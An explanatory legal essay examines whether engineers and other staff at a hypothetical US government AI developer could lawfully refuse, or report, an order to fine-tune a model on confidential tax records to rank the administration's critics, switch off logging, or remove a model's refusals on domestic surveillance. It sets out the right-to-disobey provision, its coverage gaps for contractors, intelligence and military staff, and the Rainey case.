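# Refusing Unlawful Orders and Reporting Misuse: The Position of Staff at a US Government AI Developer

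## Who would work for a government AI developer and which laws cover them

A government AI developer is a federal body, or a project under direct federal control, that trains and runs frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems). The United States does not have one. Private companies build the leading American models, and federal agencies mostly deal with them as customers. But in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) plans for such a program in some detail but takes no position on whether it is likely or wise.

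The government could gain control of frontier AI development without buying a company. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel firms to accept contracts that national defense requires and can direct where scarce materials and services go. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that control over computing power might by itself end frontier training outside the government's project, which would come close to nationalization in practice. How far a president could extend these powers without Congress or the courts is contested.

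An official who wants a model to serve an unlawful purpose needs staff to prepare the data, run the training, change the permissions and handle the records, at least while people still do that work. Any of them can refuse or tell someone else. When a private company owns the model, the official first has to get past its managers and lawyers. Inside the executive branch, those managers and lawyers ultimately report to the same president as the official does. That leaves the technical staff among the few people who would know about an unlawful order before it took effect.

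*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the private AI industry and counted whistleblower protections among the main ways to reduce it. A government project working under secrecy rules would presumably be even more opaque, yet Hastings-Woodhouse judged it unclear how far existing law would protect whistleblowers there. Much of that uncertainty is about who would legally employ the staff, which has to be settled first.

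### An order to a post-training engineer

Suppose an engineer works on the post-training team of a government AI developer. Post-training follows the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Staff use it to shape what the model does well and which requests it answers or refuses. One of their tools is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

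A superior tells the engineer to fine-tune the model on confidential tax records so that it can rank the administration's critics. The superior also tells the engineer to switch off logging, the automatic record of what users asked the model and what it answered. Without that record, an investigator would later lack evidence of the misuse.

The case is harder if the same engineer is told only to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests, with no mention of tax records, critics or logs. Adjusting refusals is ordinary post-training work, and some domestic surveillance is lawful, such as a search under a warrant. The objectionable purpose was explicit in the original order, but here it depends on what other people later do with the model, which the engineer may never find out.

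In both versions, the engineer first needs to know which body of law governs the job. Two engineers who work side by side and receive the same order could be covered by different laws.

### The civil service and the bodies that police it

Most civilian jobs in the executive branch belong to the federal civil service. Until the late nineteenth century these jobs were patronage, which people in power could give and take away as they liked. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which began to replace patronage with hiring on merit. The modern framework dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

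Executive-branch positions fall into three groups. The competitive service fills jobs through open competition, and the Senior Executive Service consists of senior managers. The excepted service, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, covers jobs for which competitive examination is impracticable or another way of recruiting works better. A government AI developer would probably hire many of its engineers into the excepted service, because agencies competing for scarce technical staff tend to want flexibility in hiring. These engineers would generally still be protected against retaliation. However, they might not have the separate right to appeal an ordinary dismissal, which only some excepted employees have, and only after a qualifying period.

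The important exception is Schedule Policy/Career (formerly Schedule F), a category of the excepted service for career staff in policy-influencing posts. Agencies can dismiss these employees without the usual procedure or appeal. On June 3, 2026, President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into it. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, reviewed the published list of positions and found mostly managers, but also epidemiologists and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A future list could therefore include engineers, despite their technical job titles.

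For everyone else in the civil service, the central text is section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It lists fourteen prohibited personnel practices, which are things that an official with power over other people's jobs may not do with that power. Several concern discrimination, nepotism or rigged hiring. Two of them matter most to the engineer:

- Paragraph (b)(8) bars punishing an employee for a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing whose content and recipient meet the legal conditions.
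- Paragraph (b)(9)(D), the right-to-disobey provision, bars punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to break a law, rule or regulation. (It once covered only laws. The House of Representatives' report on the *Follow the Rules Act* sets out the amendment that added rules and regulations.)

Punishment under the section includes dismissal, transfers, poor evaluations, pay decisions, orders to undergo psychiatric testing and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. An agency that moved the engineer to a job without access to the model would have taken a "personnel action," even if the salary stayed the same. Lawyers usually call these protections the Whistleblower Protection Act, after the 1989 law that put many of them in place.

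Three institutions make these rules work, to the extent that they do.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is an independent agency with no connection to the special counsels who prosecute crimes. It investigates complaints from employees who believe that a manager has committed a prohibited personnel practice against them, and it can press the agency to put things right. Separately, it receives reports of wrongdoing. The Office of Special Counsel's *Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how OSC can refer such a report to the agency concerned, which then investigates and writes its own report. OSC reviews the agency's report before sending it to the president and the responsible congressional committees. If the engineer reported the tax-record order this way, the agency that gave the order would be the first to investigate it.

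OSC is also very small. In January 2026 it had about 117 full-time employees for a federal civilian workforce of about 2.1 million, or roughly one for every 18,000 workers.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has three members and works much like a court. It decides employees' appeals against dismissal and hears retaliation cases brought by OSC. Employees can bring their own retaliation cases if OSC drops the matter or 120 days pass. If the Board finds that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, it can order the agency to correct it, and it can discipline the managers responsible. A federal court can review the Board's decisions.

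Congress designed the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to be independent of the agencies it judges, but that independence has recently shrunk. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The next day the Court declined to hear the case of a former Board member whose firing a lower court had upheld, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. An engineer who accuses an agency of retaliating on the White House's behalf would therefore be asking for a ruling from people the president can fire. In August the Senate confirmed nominees to oversight and workforce posts. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that several of them will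 lead agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits it and investigates misconduct. Inspectors general cover more of the developer's staff than OSC does, because they also cover contractors, soldiers and intelligence officers. They can report what they find, but they cannot countermand an order or reinstate someone who was fired.

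### Which rules apply to whom

The engineer's first step is to look for an SF-50. Federal civilian employees receive this form whenever their appointment changes, and it records the legal authority for the change. After the June 2026 order, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central human resources agency, instructed agencies to issue an SF-50 to each reclassified employee (Kupor, 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*). The authority code is YED for someone coming from the competitive service and YEN for someone already in the excepted service. Someone with no SF-50 is probably a contractor, a service member or a company employee, and section 2302 most likely does not apply to them.

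The table applies present law to the kinds of people who might work for a government AI developer.

| Employment status | Right to refuse | Reporting channel | Who hears a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil servants | Yes, under the right-to-disobey provision | Supervisor, inspector general, OSC or Congress, with limits on classified information | OSC investigates; the MSPB decides; federal courts can review |
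| Reclassified policy-influencing staff | Not under the statute; the agency's own rules must forbid the same punishment | Much the same channels, but agency rules replace the statutory protection | The agency's own general counsel or an equivalent office |
| Employees of intelligence agencies | The right-to-disobey provision does not apply | Inspector general, and Congress by a restricted route | Inspectors general, under separate intelligence rules; the FBI has its own procedure |
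| Uniformed personnel | The duty to obey covers only lawful orders, but a court-martial may judge the refusal | Chain of command, inspector general or Congress | Inspectors general investigate; boards that correct military records can grant relief |
| Contractor staff, including at contractor-run national laboratories | The right-to-disobey provision does not apply; safety law covers some dangerous work | Inspector general of the contracting agency, Congress, contract officials or company management | That inspector general investigates; the agency head decides; a federal court can follow |
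| Employees of a private company under federal direction | No general federal right; state law may give one | As for contractor staff if there is a federal contract; otherwise whatever state or sector law provides | As for contractor staff if there is a federal contract; otherwise usually a state agency or a court |

For reclassified staff, an executive order tells agencies to forbid the same fourteen practices by internal rule, but this protection is weak because the agency enforces the rule itself. Under the Office of Personnel Management's *Policy Template*, a model text that agencies may adapt, the employee complains to the agency's general counsel, whose office decides the case, and nobody outside the agency reviews the decision. The engineer in the running example would be asking lawyers at the agency that gave the order to rule that its managers had acted unlawfully.

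The Office of Special Counsel's *Prohibited Personnel Practices FAQs* rule out complaints from contractors' employees, even those who work directly for a federal agency. This matters for AI because contractors run the Energy Department's large weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which are federal sites. A researcher there may spend a whole career working on government secrets in a government building without ever being a federal employee.

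Contractor staff have their own statute, which Congress started as a pilot in the defense authorization act for 2013 and made permanent in 2016. (Defense Department and NASA contractors have a close equivalent, and contractors to intelligence agencies come under different rules.) The statute forbids a contractor to punish an employee for disclosing a breach of the law that governs a federal contract, a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety, abuse of authority, or gross mismanagement or waste. Because this language covers disclosure, an engineer on a contractor's payroll who reports the tax-record order has a recognizable claim, while one who refuses to carry it out and tells nobody why is in a much weaker position.

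Workplace-safety law fills only a small part of that gap. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task when they reasonably fear death or serious injury. That right would not cover the engineer told to rank critics from tax records, because the task poses no physical danger to the engineer.

Legal coverage is hardest to determine for staff at private companies. If the government uses the Defense Production Act to force a contract on a developer, the developer's staff become contractor staff and gain at least the protections just described. If officials rely on pressure or informal requests without a contract, the contractor statute does not apply. State law may then protect staff better than federal law. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, section 1102.5 of the Labor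 Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in a violation of state or federal law. Courts have rarely had to decide whether employees could enforce that rule against a company acting on federal instructions, perhaps under a secrecy order.

### How the developer's legal form picks the row

The structure of a national AI project would determine most of its staff's rights, although nobody would choose that structure with whistleblower law in mind. Even small differences in structure greatly affect those rights.

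The simplest case is a new office in a civilian department such as Commerce or Energy, with staff on the federal payroll. Its engineers would be ordinary civil servants with the full set of protections, unless the president reclassified them.

Staff of a government corporation would be protected nearly as well. Planners might choose this form, which the Tennessee Valley Authority has, to avoid ordinary pay and purchasing rules. Most of section 2302's list of prohibited personnel practices does not apply to such corporations, but the protections for whistleblowing and for refusing unlawful orders do. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, though, because the definition of "agency" includes corporations for both purposes, while the definition of "personnel action" mentions their employees separately only in connection with disclosures. The natural reading is that an engineer in an otherwise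 covered position has both protections, but an agency lawyer could argue that the one for refusing orders does not apply.

The statute would not cover the same team if it worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). It excludes the NSA by name, along with six other intelligence bodies: the CIA, the FBI, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The exclusion applies whether or not a particular employee does intelligence work, so an engineer who tunes a general-purpose model at the NSA is also excluded.

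Civilian employees of the Defense Department generally have the ordinary protections, but the president can exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, provided that the decision comes before the personnel action in dispute. In *Czarkowski v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2004), which concerned a Navy special projects office, a federal appeals court held that the president or a lawful delegate had to have made this determination. The Board could not infer an exclusion from documents suggesting that the office did intelligence work.

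An agency cannot dismiss an engineer and then defeat the complaint by having the team classed as an intelligence unit. It can, however, obtain that determination first and dismiss the engineer afterwards. A developer that also trained models for scientific research or ordinary office work might not meet the "principal function" test, but the president has a second, looser power to exclude individual positions where "conditions of good administration" make it necessary, whether or not the work involves intelligence. This exclusion must also come before the personnel action. Because either exclusion could be made after an engineer joins, an engineer who checked the paperwork then should check it again before refusing an order.

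During a takeover of an existing company, staff might spend months as private employees and then as contractor staff before applying for federal jobs. Section 2302 covers applicants as well as employees, and it protects disclosures made before a person applied. In *Abernathy v. Department of the Army* (2022), the MSPB accepted that it could hear a contractor employee's reprisal claim because the employee had applied for a job with a federal agency and been rejected. An engineer who reported misuse to the government while working for the company could therefore go to OSC and the Board if the new federal developer refused to hire them because of the report. OSC could not have taken the engineer's complaint if the company had dismissed them earlier for the same report.

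A large project would probably include all of these groups. A civil servant might lead the post-training team, a contractor's employee might run the computing cluster and its logs, and a military officer might control access to the tax data. Carrying out the order in the running example would require all three, and each would have different protection for refusing. The officials behind the order would also have some choice about whom to ask. If the civil servant refuses to switch off the logging, the officials can ask the contractor's employee, whom the right-to-disobey provision does not cover.

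## Deciding whether an order is unlawful

Even a civil servant with full protection can be disciplined for refusing an order they wrongly judged unlawful. The right-to-disobey provision protects a refusal only if the order "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation." Refusing any other order is insubordination, even if the order is foolish or cruel. The engineer has to decide quickly, with only some of the facts, whether the order meets this test, and a tribunal may disagree a year later.

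### The test for civilians

On the natural reading of those words, the order must leave the employee no lawful way to carry it out, and the person breaking the law must be the employee. A task is not unlawful merely because it serves an unlawful plan made at the top of the agency, or because the employee has good reason to suspect that a colleague will later misuse the result.

Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026) stress in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* that disagreement with a policy is no ground for refusal, but their examples show that the line is hard to draw. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff who released legally protected information on a superior's orders would themselves be breaking the law. Gotbaum and O'Keefe put Tracee Mergen in the same group. Mergen, an FBI supervisor, quit after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good,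 and they think Mergen had an option other than quitting. That seems doubtful, because the statute protecting employees who refuse unlawful orders excludes the FBI. An order to drop an investigation also usually falls within a superior's discretion, so even a disgraceful one may not require anyone to break a law.

Employees who frame a policy dispute as a legal one tend to lose. In a case that reached the Federal Circuit (2017), which reviews most decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board, an employee named Standley relied on the defense authorization act for 2008. An administrative judge found that Standley's reports concerned "a policy decision." The judge also rejected, for lack of evidence, Standley's claim that the agency had retaliated over a refusal to obey an order to violate the act.

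The kind of rule the order would break also matters. Statutes always count, but regulations have counted only since 2017, when Congress added them in response to the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016). Timothy Rainey oversaw a training contract at the State Department. His supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he believed this would break the government's purchasing regulations, and he lost his oversight duties. The court held that "a law" meant a statute, so Rainey had no claim even if he was right about the regulations. The 2017 amendment would help someone in his position today, but in *Arthur Fisher v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board declined to apply it to refusals that came before it.

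*Rainey* still leaves doubt about whether staff can rely on two other sources of law when refusing an order, one of which is court orders. The judges thought it unlikely that a court order was "a law," and the amendment did not add court orders. Gotbaum and O'Keefe cite Social Security staff who kept giving DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, access to records after a court had barred it from seeing them. If those staff had refused, they would have had a stronger case citing the privacy statute behind the court's order than the order itself.

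It is also unsettled whether the Constitution counts as a "law" that employees may refuse to break. Gotbaum and O'Keefe include it, and it would be surprising if a tribunal disagreed. But the provision does not mention the Constitution, and *Rainey* equates "law" with statutes, though nobody in that case raised the constitutional question. An engineer who thinks an order violates free speech would be wise to find a statute that forbids the same thing.

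Internal policies are an even weaker basis for refusing an order. A government AI developer would probably have many of them, such as policies on how a model may be used and when it may be released. In *Baillie v. Department of Energy* (2022), a dispute about starting pay, the Merit Systems Protection Board left open whether an agency's policy documents are "rules." Because the case was about a report of wrongdoing, the Board needed only to find that a reasonable person could take them for rules. That lenient test may not apply to someone who refuses an order. The head of the agency can also usually change or waive an internal policy, and the order would then no longer conflict with it.

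### When the employee is reasonably mistaken

The engineer might study the statute, conclude in good faith that the order violates it, refuse, and turn out to be wrong. For reports of wrongdoing, a reasonable belief is enough. In *Yomi v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied the usual test of whether a disinterested observer with the same essential facts would reasonably conclude that the government had done wrong.

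The right-to-disobey provision does not include the words "reasonably believes". In the text that the House of Representatives printed with its 2017 report, they appear in the paragraph on disclosures but not in the one on refusals. The Merit Systems Protection Board compared the two provisions in Rainey's case in 2015, although it decided the case on a different point.

Neither the Board nor the Federal Circuit appears to have ruled directly on a reasonable mistake under this provision, and there is little case law on the provision at all. Zuckerman Law's *OSC's Role in Protecting Whistleblowers* (2014), a practitioners' guide, found no decision that directly applied it in the 25 years after Congress passed it. According to the House report, employees had rarely invoked it.

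A mistaken refusal would probably go unprotected. In *Rainey*, the court treated small differences in wording between neighboring paragraphs as deliberate. It also stressed that Congress had moved cautiously because the provision overturned a long-standing principle that employees should comply first and complain later. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text in 1988 described it as balancing citizens' right to a law-abiding government against managers' wish to prevent insubordination.

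A decent counterargument is that if the right to refuse protects only people who turn out to be correct, many who are correct but unsure will not use it, which defeats much of its purpose. A sympathetic tribunal might accept this argument, but an engineer should not count on it.

The Federal Circuit's *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009) gives some idea of how judges treat weak refusals. Kenneth Pedeleose, an industrial engineer, would not answer an investigator's questions because he thought the investigation was illegal. His agency suspended him for thirty days, and the court upheld the suspension. It found that he had only an "unsupported subjective belief" and cited an earlier case about an instruction that "was not unlawful on its face." The court did not rule on the right-to-disobey provision, and Pedeleose's belief was not reasonable, but the case does show that a sincere belief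 is not enough to justify a refusal. According to a law firm's summary, *Obey now, grieve later rule*, the Board had at first sided with Pedeleose, then reversed itself because the exception it had made would have defeated the rule.

An employee who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is unlawful has few defenses. When an agency charges someone with insubordination, it must show that it was entitled to have the order obeyed. Zuckerman Law traces this rule to a 1994 case in which a supervisor had demanded documents that were partly covered by a lawyer's privilege. A year later the Board added that the defense also requires that obedience threaten the employee with irreparable harm. If the order was lawful, the defense fails on the first requirement. The remaining exceptions, which ARLnow's *Can Feds Refuse to Comply with Unlawful Orders* (2013) quotes from a Board decision, concern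 clear danger and irreparable harm to the employee. A mistake about surveillance law would rarely involve either.

### The test for troops

The military officer who controls access to the tax data is in a worse position, because military law presumes that orders are lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial, an executive order that sets out military trial rules and explains the offenses, states that an order to perform a military duty is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate." The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime."

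Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires troops to refuse illegal orders. According to a more exact article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, the Code does not define an unlawful order or make obeying one a crime in itself. It punishes disobedience only when the order is lawful. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a strong professional norm.

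Someone who obeys an unlawful order can still be convicted of the crime it involved. The rule, as quoted in the security publication War on the Rocks, is that acting under orders is a defense unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known." A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley under this standard for killing civilians at My Lai in Vietnam.

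Many orders fall between these two standards because they are unlawful but not obviously so. A service member who obeys one will usually have a defense. One who refuses has to persuade a court-martial that the order was unlawful. The members of the panel, the military's version of a jury, are the most likely to sympathize, but they may not get to decide that question. In *United States v. New*, a soldier refused an order to wear United Nations insignia on his Army uniform. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful without putting the question to the panel. The soldier received a bad-conduct discharge, and the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction.

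The form of the order affects the charge for disobeying it. A second Lawfare article explains that Article 90 of the Code covers an order that a superior commissioned officer gives to a particular subordinate, while Article 92 also covers general orders from officials such as the secretary of the Army. A direct instruction to open the tax files could fall under Article 90. A standing order to grant every data request from the AI developer would fall under Article 92 and would look more innocent because it would not mention tax records.

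Even stating the rule has become contentious. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other members of Congress told troops in a video that they "can refuse illegal orders." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured Kelly, saying he had described lawful operations as illegal and counseled troops to refuse related orders. In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted Kelly a preliminary injunction on free-speech grounds. The reasoning depended on Kelly being retired, so an active-duty officer who repeated the same sentence to colleagues would have much less protection.

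### Who settles the law inside the executive branch

The engineer's superior may answer a legal objection by saying that the Justice Department has already approved the order. This matters because executive branch agencies treat the Attorney General's legal opinions as binding. Most of these opinions come from the department's Office of Legal Counsel. An engineer cannot request one, as the White House and heads of departments can, and may not be able to read an existing one because the office keeps many of them confidential.

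Opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can be wrong. In 2001 the office secretly approved the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program. In 2004 its new head concluded that part of the program lacked legal support. Anyone who refused to work on that part in 2002 would have been defying an opinion that the department later abandoned.

President Trump made this practice a formal command in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees" when they act in their official roles. Employees may not advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States unless the president authorizes it or the Attorney General does so in writing. The order does not define an opinion or require one to be in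 writing. It uses the civil service's definition of "employee," so section 7 does not cover contractors' staff or uniformed troops.

A controlling legal interpretation from the president or the Attorney General affects the engineer mainly by changing what colleagues can do. The developer's lawyers cannot officially advise that an order is unlawful once the Attorney General has decided that it is lawful, and a manager can bring a simple disciplinary charge that the engineer ignored a controlling interpretation. But a manager's own assurance that the order is legal is not a controlling interpretation, so it is worth asking whether one exists and who signed it.

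The order does not remove the right to disobey. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and section 8 of this order requires agencies to apply it consistently with applicable law. The test under the statute is still whether the instruction would have required a violation. An engineer who refuses is also not obviously advancing a "position of the United States," because the engineer is declining to act and can make clear that the view is personal.

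The Board hears the case first. It belongs to the executive branch, and section 7 seems broad enough to cover its members. If the Attorney General has declared the tax-record order lawful, the administration could argue that they must agree, and the president can fire them if they do not. The Federal Circuit, which hears the appeal, is not constrained in this way. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal courts have had to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading. An engineer with a strong case against a Justice Department opinion will therefore probably lose at the Board but may win on appeal.

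### The tax-records order

The explicit version of the order in the running example is about as clearly unlawful as such cases get. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns and related information confidential and bars federal employees from disclosing them unless the Code allows it. Section 7213 makes willful unauthorized disclosure a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 7213A makes it a crime for a federal employee even to inspect such records willfully and without authority.

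The argument that training a model on the records discloses them to nobody is weak on these facts. An agency lawyer might make it because the Code defines disclosure as making the information known to "any person," and a model is not a person in law. But the IRS would have to pass the records to the developer's staff, the engineer would have to examine them to prepare the training data, and the finished model would reveal something about named people to whoever used it.

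The Code's exceptions let officials use returns to administer the tax system and let a court release them for some criminal investigations. The president can also obtain a return by personally signing a request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason, but the return goes only to the president or to White House staff named in the request. None of these exceptions permits a bulk transfer to rank critics.

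Section 7217 bars the president, the vice president, their staffs and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Ranking people is not an audit, so the section would not apply until the White House sent the IRS the names at the top of the list.

The Privacy Act gives the engineer another good argument. It generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions for statutory authority, consent and authorized law enforcement. A ranking of the administration's critics fits none of these exceptions. The engineer can therefore base the free-speech objection on a statute, as *Rainey* seems to require.

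The instruction to switch off logging is a weaker ground for refusal. Federal records law requires agency heads to document what their agencies do, but it does not clearly oblige an engineer to keep a particular log running. Deleting existing logs would be more plainly unlawful, since agencies may destroy records only under approved schedules. The tax records are therefore the stronger ground for an engineer to cite first when refusing the whole order. If the order to the officer who controls the data spells out the plan, it directs a crime and is no longer presumed lawful.

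### The order to remove refusals

A superior may instead ask only for a model that stops refusing domestic surveillance requests. No statute forbids a model to answer such requests, so the order is what the older cases call "lawful on its face". An engineer who refused it would have little legal protection, even if they strongly suspected that unlawful surveillance would follow.

An official could disguise the first order by breaking it up until it resembled this one. For example, one contractor might replace the names in the tax records with codes. An engineer would then receive a table of unlabeled numbers and fine-tune a model to produce a ranking, and someone else would later match the codes to names. The engineer would have seen nothing recognizable as a tax return, and no single instruction to that engineer would "require the individual" to break a law knowingly. This can also happen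 without any intent to deceive, because large engineering teams already divide work this way and secrecy rules divide it further.

General-purpose models make it harder to judge whether an order is unlawful. A clerk who hands over a file usually knows which file it is and who wants it. An engineer who changes a model's behavior changes it for every user with access, and the same change may serve both a lawful investigation of a kidnapping and an unlawful search for protesters. Any violation happens when someone uses the model, and the post-training team may not have access to the logs that would show it.

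Classification can hide the purpose as well. A superior may truthfully tell the engineer that a legal authority exists and that the engineer lacks the clearance to see it. A superior with no legal authority for the order would say the same thing, and the engineer has no way to tell the two cases apart.

Even an employee who knows all the facts may be unable to tell whether an order is lawful, because the law on AI surveillance is unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone-location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether agencies may buy similar data from commercial brokers. Nor has it decided whether using an AI system to combine many lawfully held records into a detailed portrait of someone's life counts as a new search, and good lawyers disagree about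 this. An engineer who refuses an order because they think such analysis is unconstitutional might lose their job even if a court agrees with them years later.

Staff can also refuse too early or too late. In *Pedeleose*, the judges criticized the employee for refusing before the investigator could ask any substantive questions, since he could hardly have known whether the investigation was legal. An engineer who refuses as soon as they suspect a problem risks the same criticism, but if they wait for proof, they may have already built the tool.

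A sensible middle course is to ask in writing what data the model will process, who will use it, under what legal authority, and whether logging will stay on. A specific answer may confirm a suspected statutory violation or dispel the suspicion. The lack of an answer does not make the order unlawful, but it may help support a report, which requires only a reasonable belief.

### Where to get legal advice

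The nearest lawyers work for the developer's general counsel, and their client is the agency. They may have to report what the engineer tells them, and the Attorney General's opinions bind them. They can explain the official legal position, but they are a poor choice for a frank talk about whether to refuse.

An employee can ask an inspector general's office whether an order is lawful, but the answer can be used against them. Pedeleose asked the Defense Department's inspector general whether the investigation was legal, and the office told him to cooperate. He still refused, and the court cited that advice when it ruled against him. Inspectors general also have whistleblower coordinators, who can explain an employee's rights but may not act as the employee's lawyer.

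Union representatives can help at short notice, though they are often not lawyers. The president can exclude agencies with national security work from collective bargaining, so a government AI developer might have no union.

A private employment lawyer owes loyalty to the engineer alone and must keep what the engineer says confidential. But Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) notes that most employees who face an immediate order lack the time or money to consult one. It adds that even some lawyers who represent federal employees do not know about the right to disobey, because they focus on the better-known protections for disclosures.

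Nonprofit groups reduce the cost of legal advice. Gotbaum and O'Keefe list several, including the Rise Up Federal Workers Legal Defense Network and The Orders Project. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* collects provisions of the Uniform Code, the Manual for Courts-Martial and other federal statutes. Service members can also consult military defense counsel, who represent them individually, unlike the judge advocate who advises their commander.

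Talking to an outside adviser might break the law that the engineer is trying to uphold. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality does not authorize anyone to give them classified material, and showing a taxpayer's records to a lawyer could itself be an unlawful disclosure. In the tax-records case, the engineer can describe the order in general terms without sharing the records. In a classified program, even a general description may be classified, and the engineer would need the agency's permission to consult a lawyer with the right clearance.

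## Refusing an order: rights, duties and risks

According to the Federal Circuit, federal employees before 1989 had no right to refuse a superior's order, even one they believed to be illegal. They had to obey it first and complain afterwards.

This rule came from labor relations, where it makes good sense. If a worker thinks the union contract forbids a task, the work can go ahead while the union files a grievance, and an arbitrator can award compensation later. In 1987 Carol Bonosaro of the Senior Executives Association asked a House subcommittee to keep the rule for federal employees, except where lives were at risk. The Federal Managers Association also wanted to keep it, arguing that employees could already use grievance procedures.

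The rule works badly when obeying does damage that a grievance cannot undo. If the engineer trains the model on the tax records and wins a grievance a year later, officials will still know whom the model ranked highest.

The right-to-disobey provision, which Congress passed in 1989, lets an employee refuse first when an order would require breaking the law. The legal dispute is then about whether the agency may punish the refusal. The provision covers threats as well as punishments, so a manager may not warn an engineer that they will lose access to the model if they refuse. But it does not cancel the order or require anyone to investigate it, and the manager can still ask another engineer to carry it out.

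### Rainey's case and the Follow the Rules Act

The leading case on the provision concerns Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who refused to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor. Rainey thought the order broke the purchasing regulations because it required him to interfere in the contractor's staffing and make the contractor violate the terms of its contract. He lost his oversight duties in October 2013 and, he said, received a poor performance rating for refusing.

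The Office of Special Counsel closed Rainey's complaint without granting relief, so he took his case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An administrative judge accepted it and held the first day of a hearing. Before the second day, the Supreme Court decided another whistleblower's case, and Rainey's claim failed.

The other whistleblower was Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The statute did not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law," and the government argued that a regulation prohibited his disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in January 2015, holding that "law" meant only a statute, partly because an agency could otherwise remove the protection by writing a regulation against whistleblowing.

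That narrow reading of "law" helped MacLean because the word appeared in an exception to his protection. In the paragraph Rainey relied on, the word defined the protection itself, so the same reading protected him less. The administrative judge dismissed Rainey's case nine days after the Supreme Court's decision. In *Timothy Allen Rainey v. Department of State* (2015), the Merit Systems Protection Board agreed that the right to disobey covered only orders to do something that a statute forbids.

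Rainey told the Federal Circuit that it made no sense for protection to depend on whether Congress or an agency had written a rule, and that the purchasing regulations had the full force of law. The judges replied that most regulations have that force and that the statute did not distinguish important regulations from unimportant ones. They ruled against him in June 2016, although they thought his policy arguments had some weight and said that Congress could change the text. They noted that Congress could have provided broader protection by covering refusals of orders to "act unlawfully."

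Congress chose a smaller change, the Follow the Rules Act. Representative Sean Duffy introduced it that September, and it became law in June 2017 after a second attempt. It added "rule, or regulation" after "law," which covers a case like Rainey's but leaves the doubts about court orders and internal policies unresolved.

In an estimate printed in the House of Representatives report, the Congressional Budget Office said the amendment was unlikely to increase whistleblower cases by even 20 percent, and that such a rise would cost less than $500,000 a year. The committee removed a clause that would have limited the amendment to later punishments, because it believed the bill only clarified what Congress had always meant. The Board has nevertheless declined to apply the amendment to earlier refusals.

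### What the provision leaves out

An order can be dangerous without being unlawful. Suppose a superior tells the engineer to release a model to thousands of officials before the safety team has finished testing it. If the developer's own policy is the only thing that requires the tests, the engineer probably has no protected right to refuse, even with a good technical objection.

Congress has occasionally protected refusals on moral grounds. A federal death-penalty statute lets prison and Justice Department staff refuse to take part in an execution that violates their moral or religious convictions, even if the execution is lawful. No comparable statute covers work on AI models.

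The provision also doesn't cover orders where someone else does the unlawful part, such as an order to build a tool that a colleague later uses for illegal searches. But in some of these cases, building the tool is itself a crime. Under section 2 of Title 18, a person who helps someone else commit a federal crime is also guilty of it if they know about the crime in advance and intend to help bring it about. An engineer who has been told that a tool is for an illegal search would therefore break the law by building it, and can argue that the order required them to commit a crime. An engineer who only suspects the purpose is unlikely to be guilty of anything, so their claim to protection is weak.

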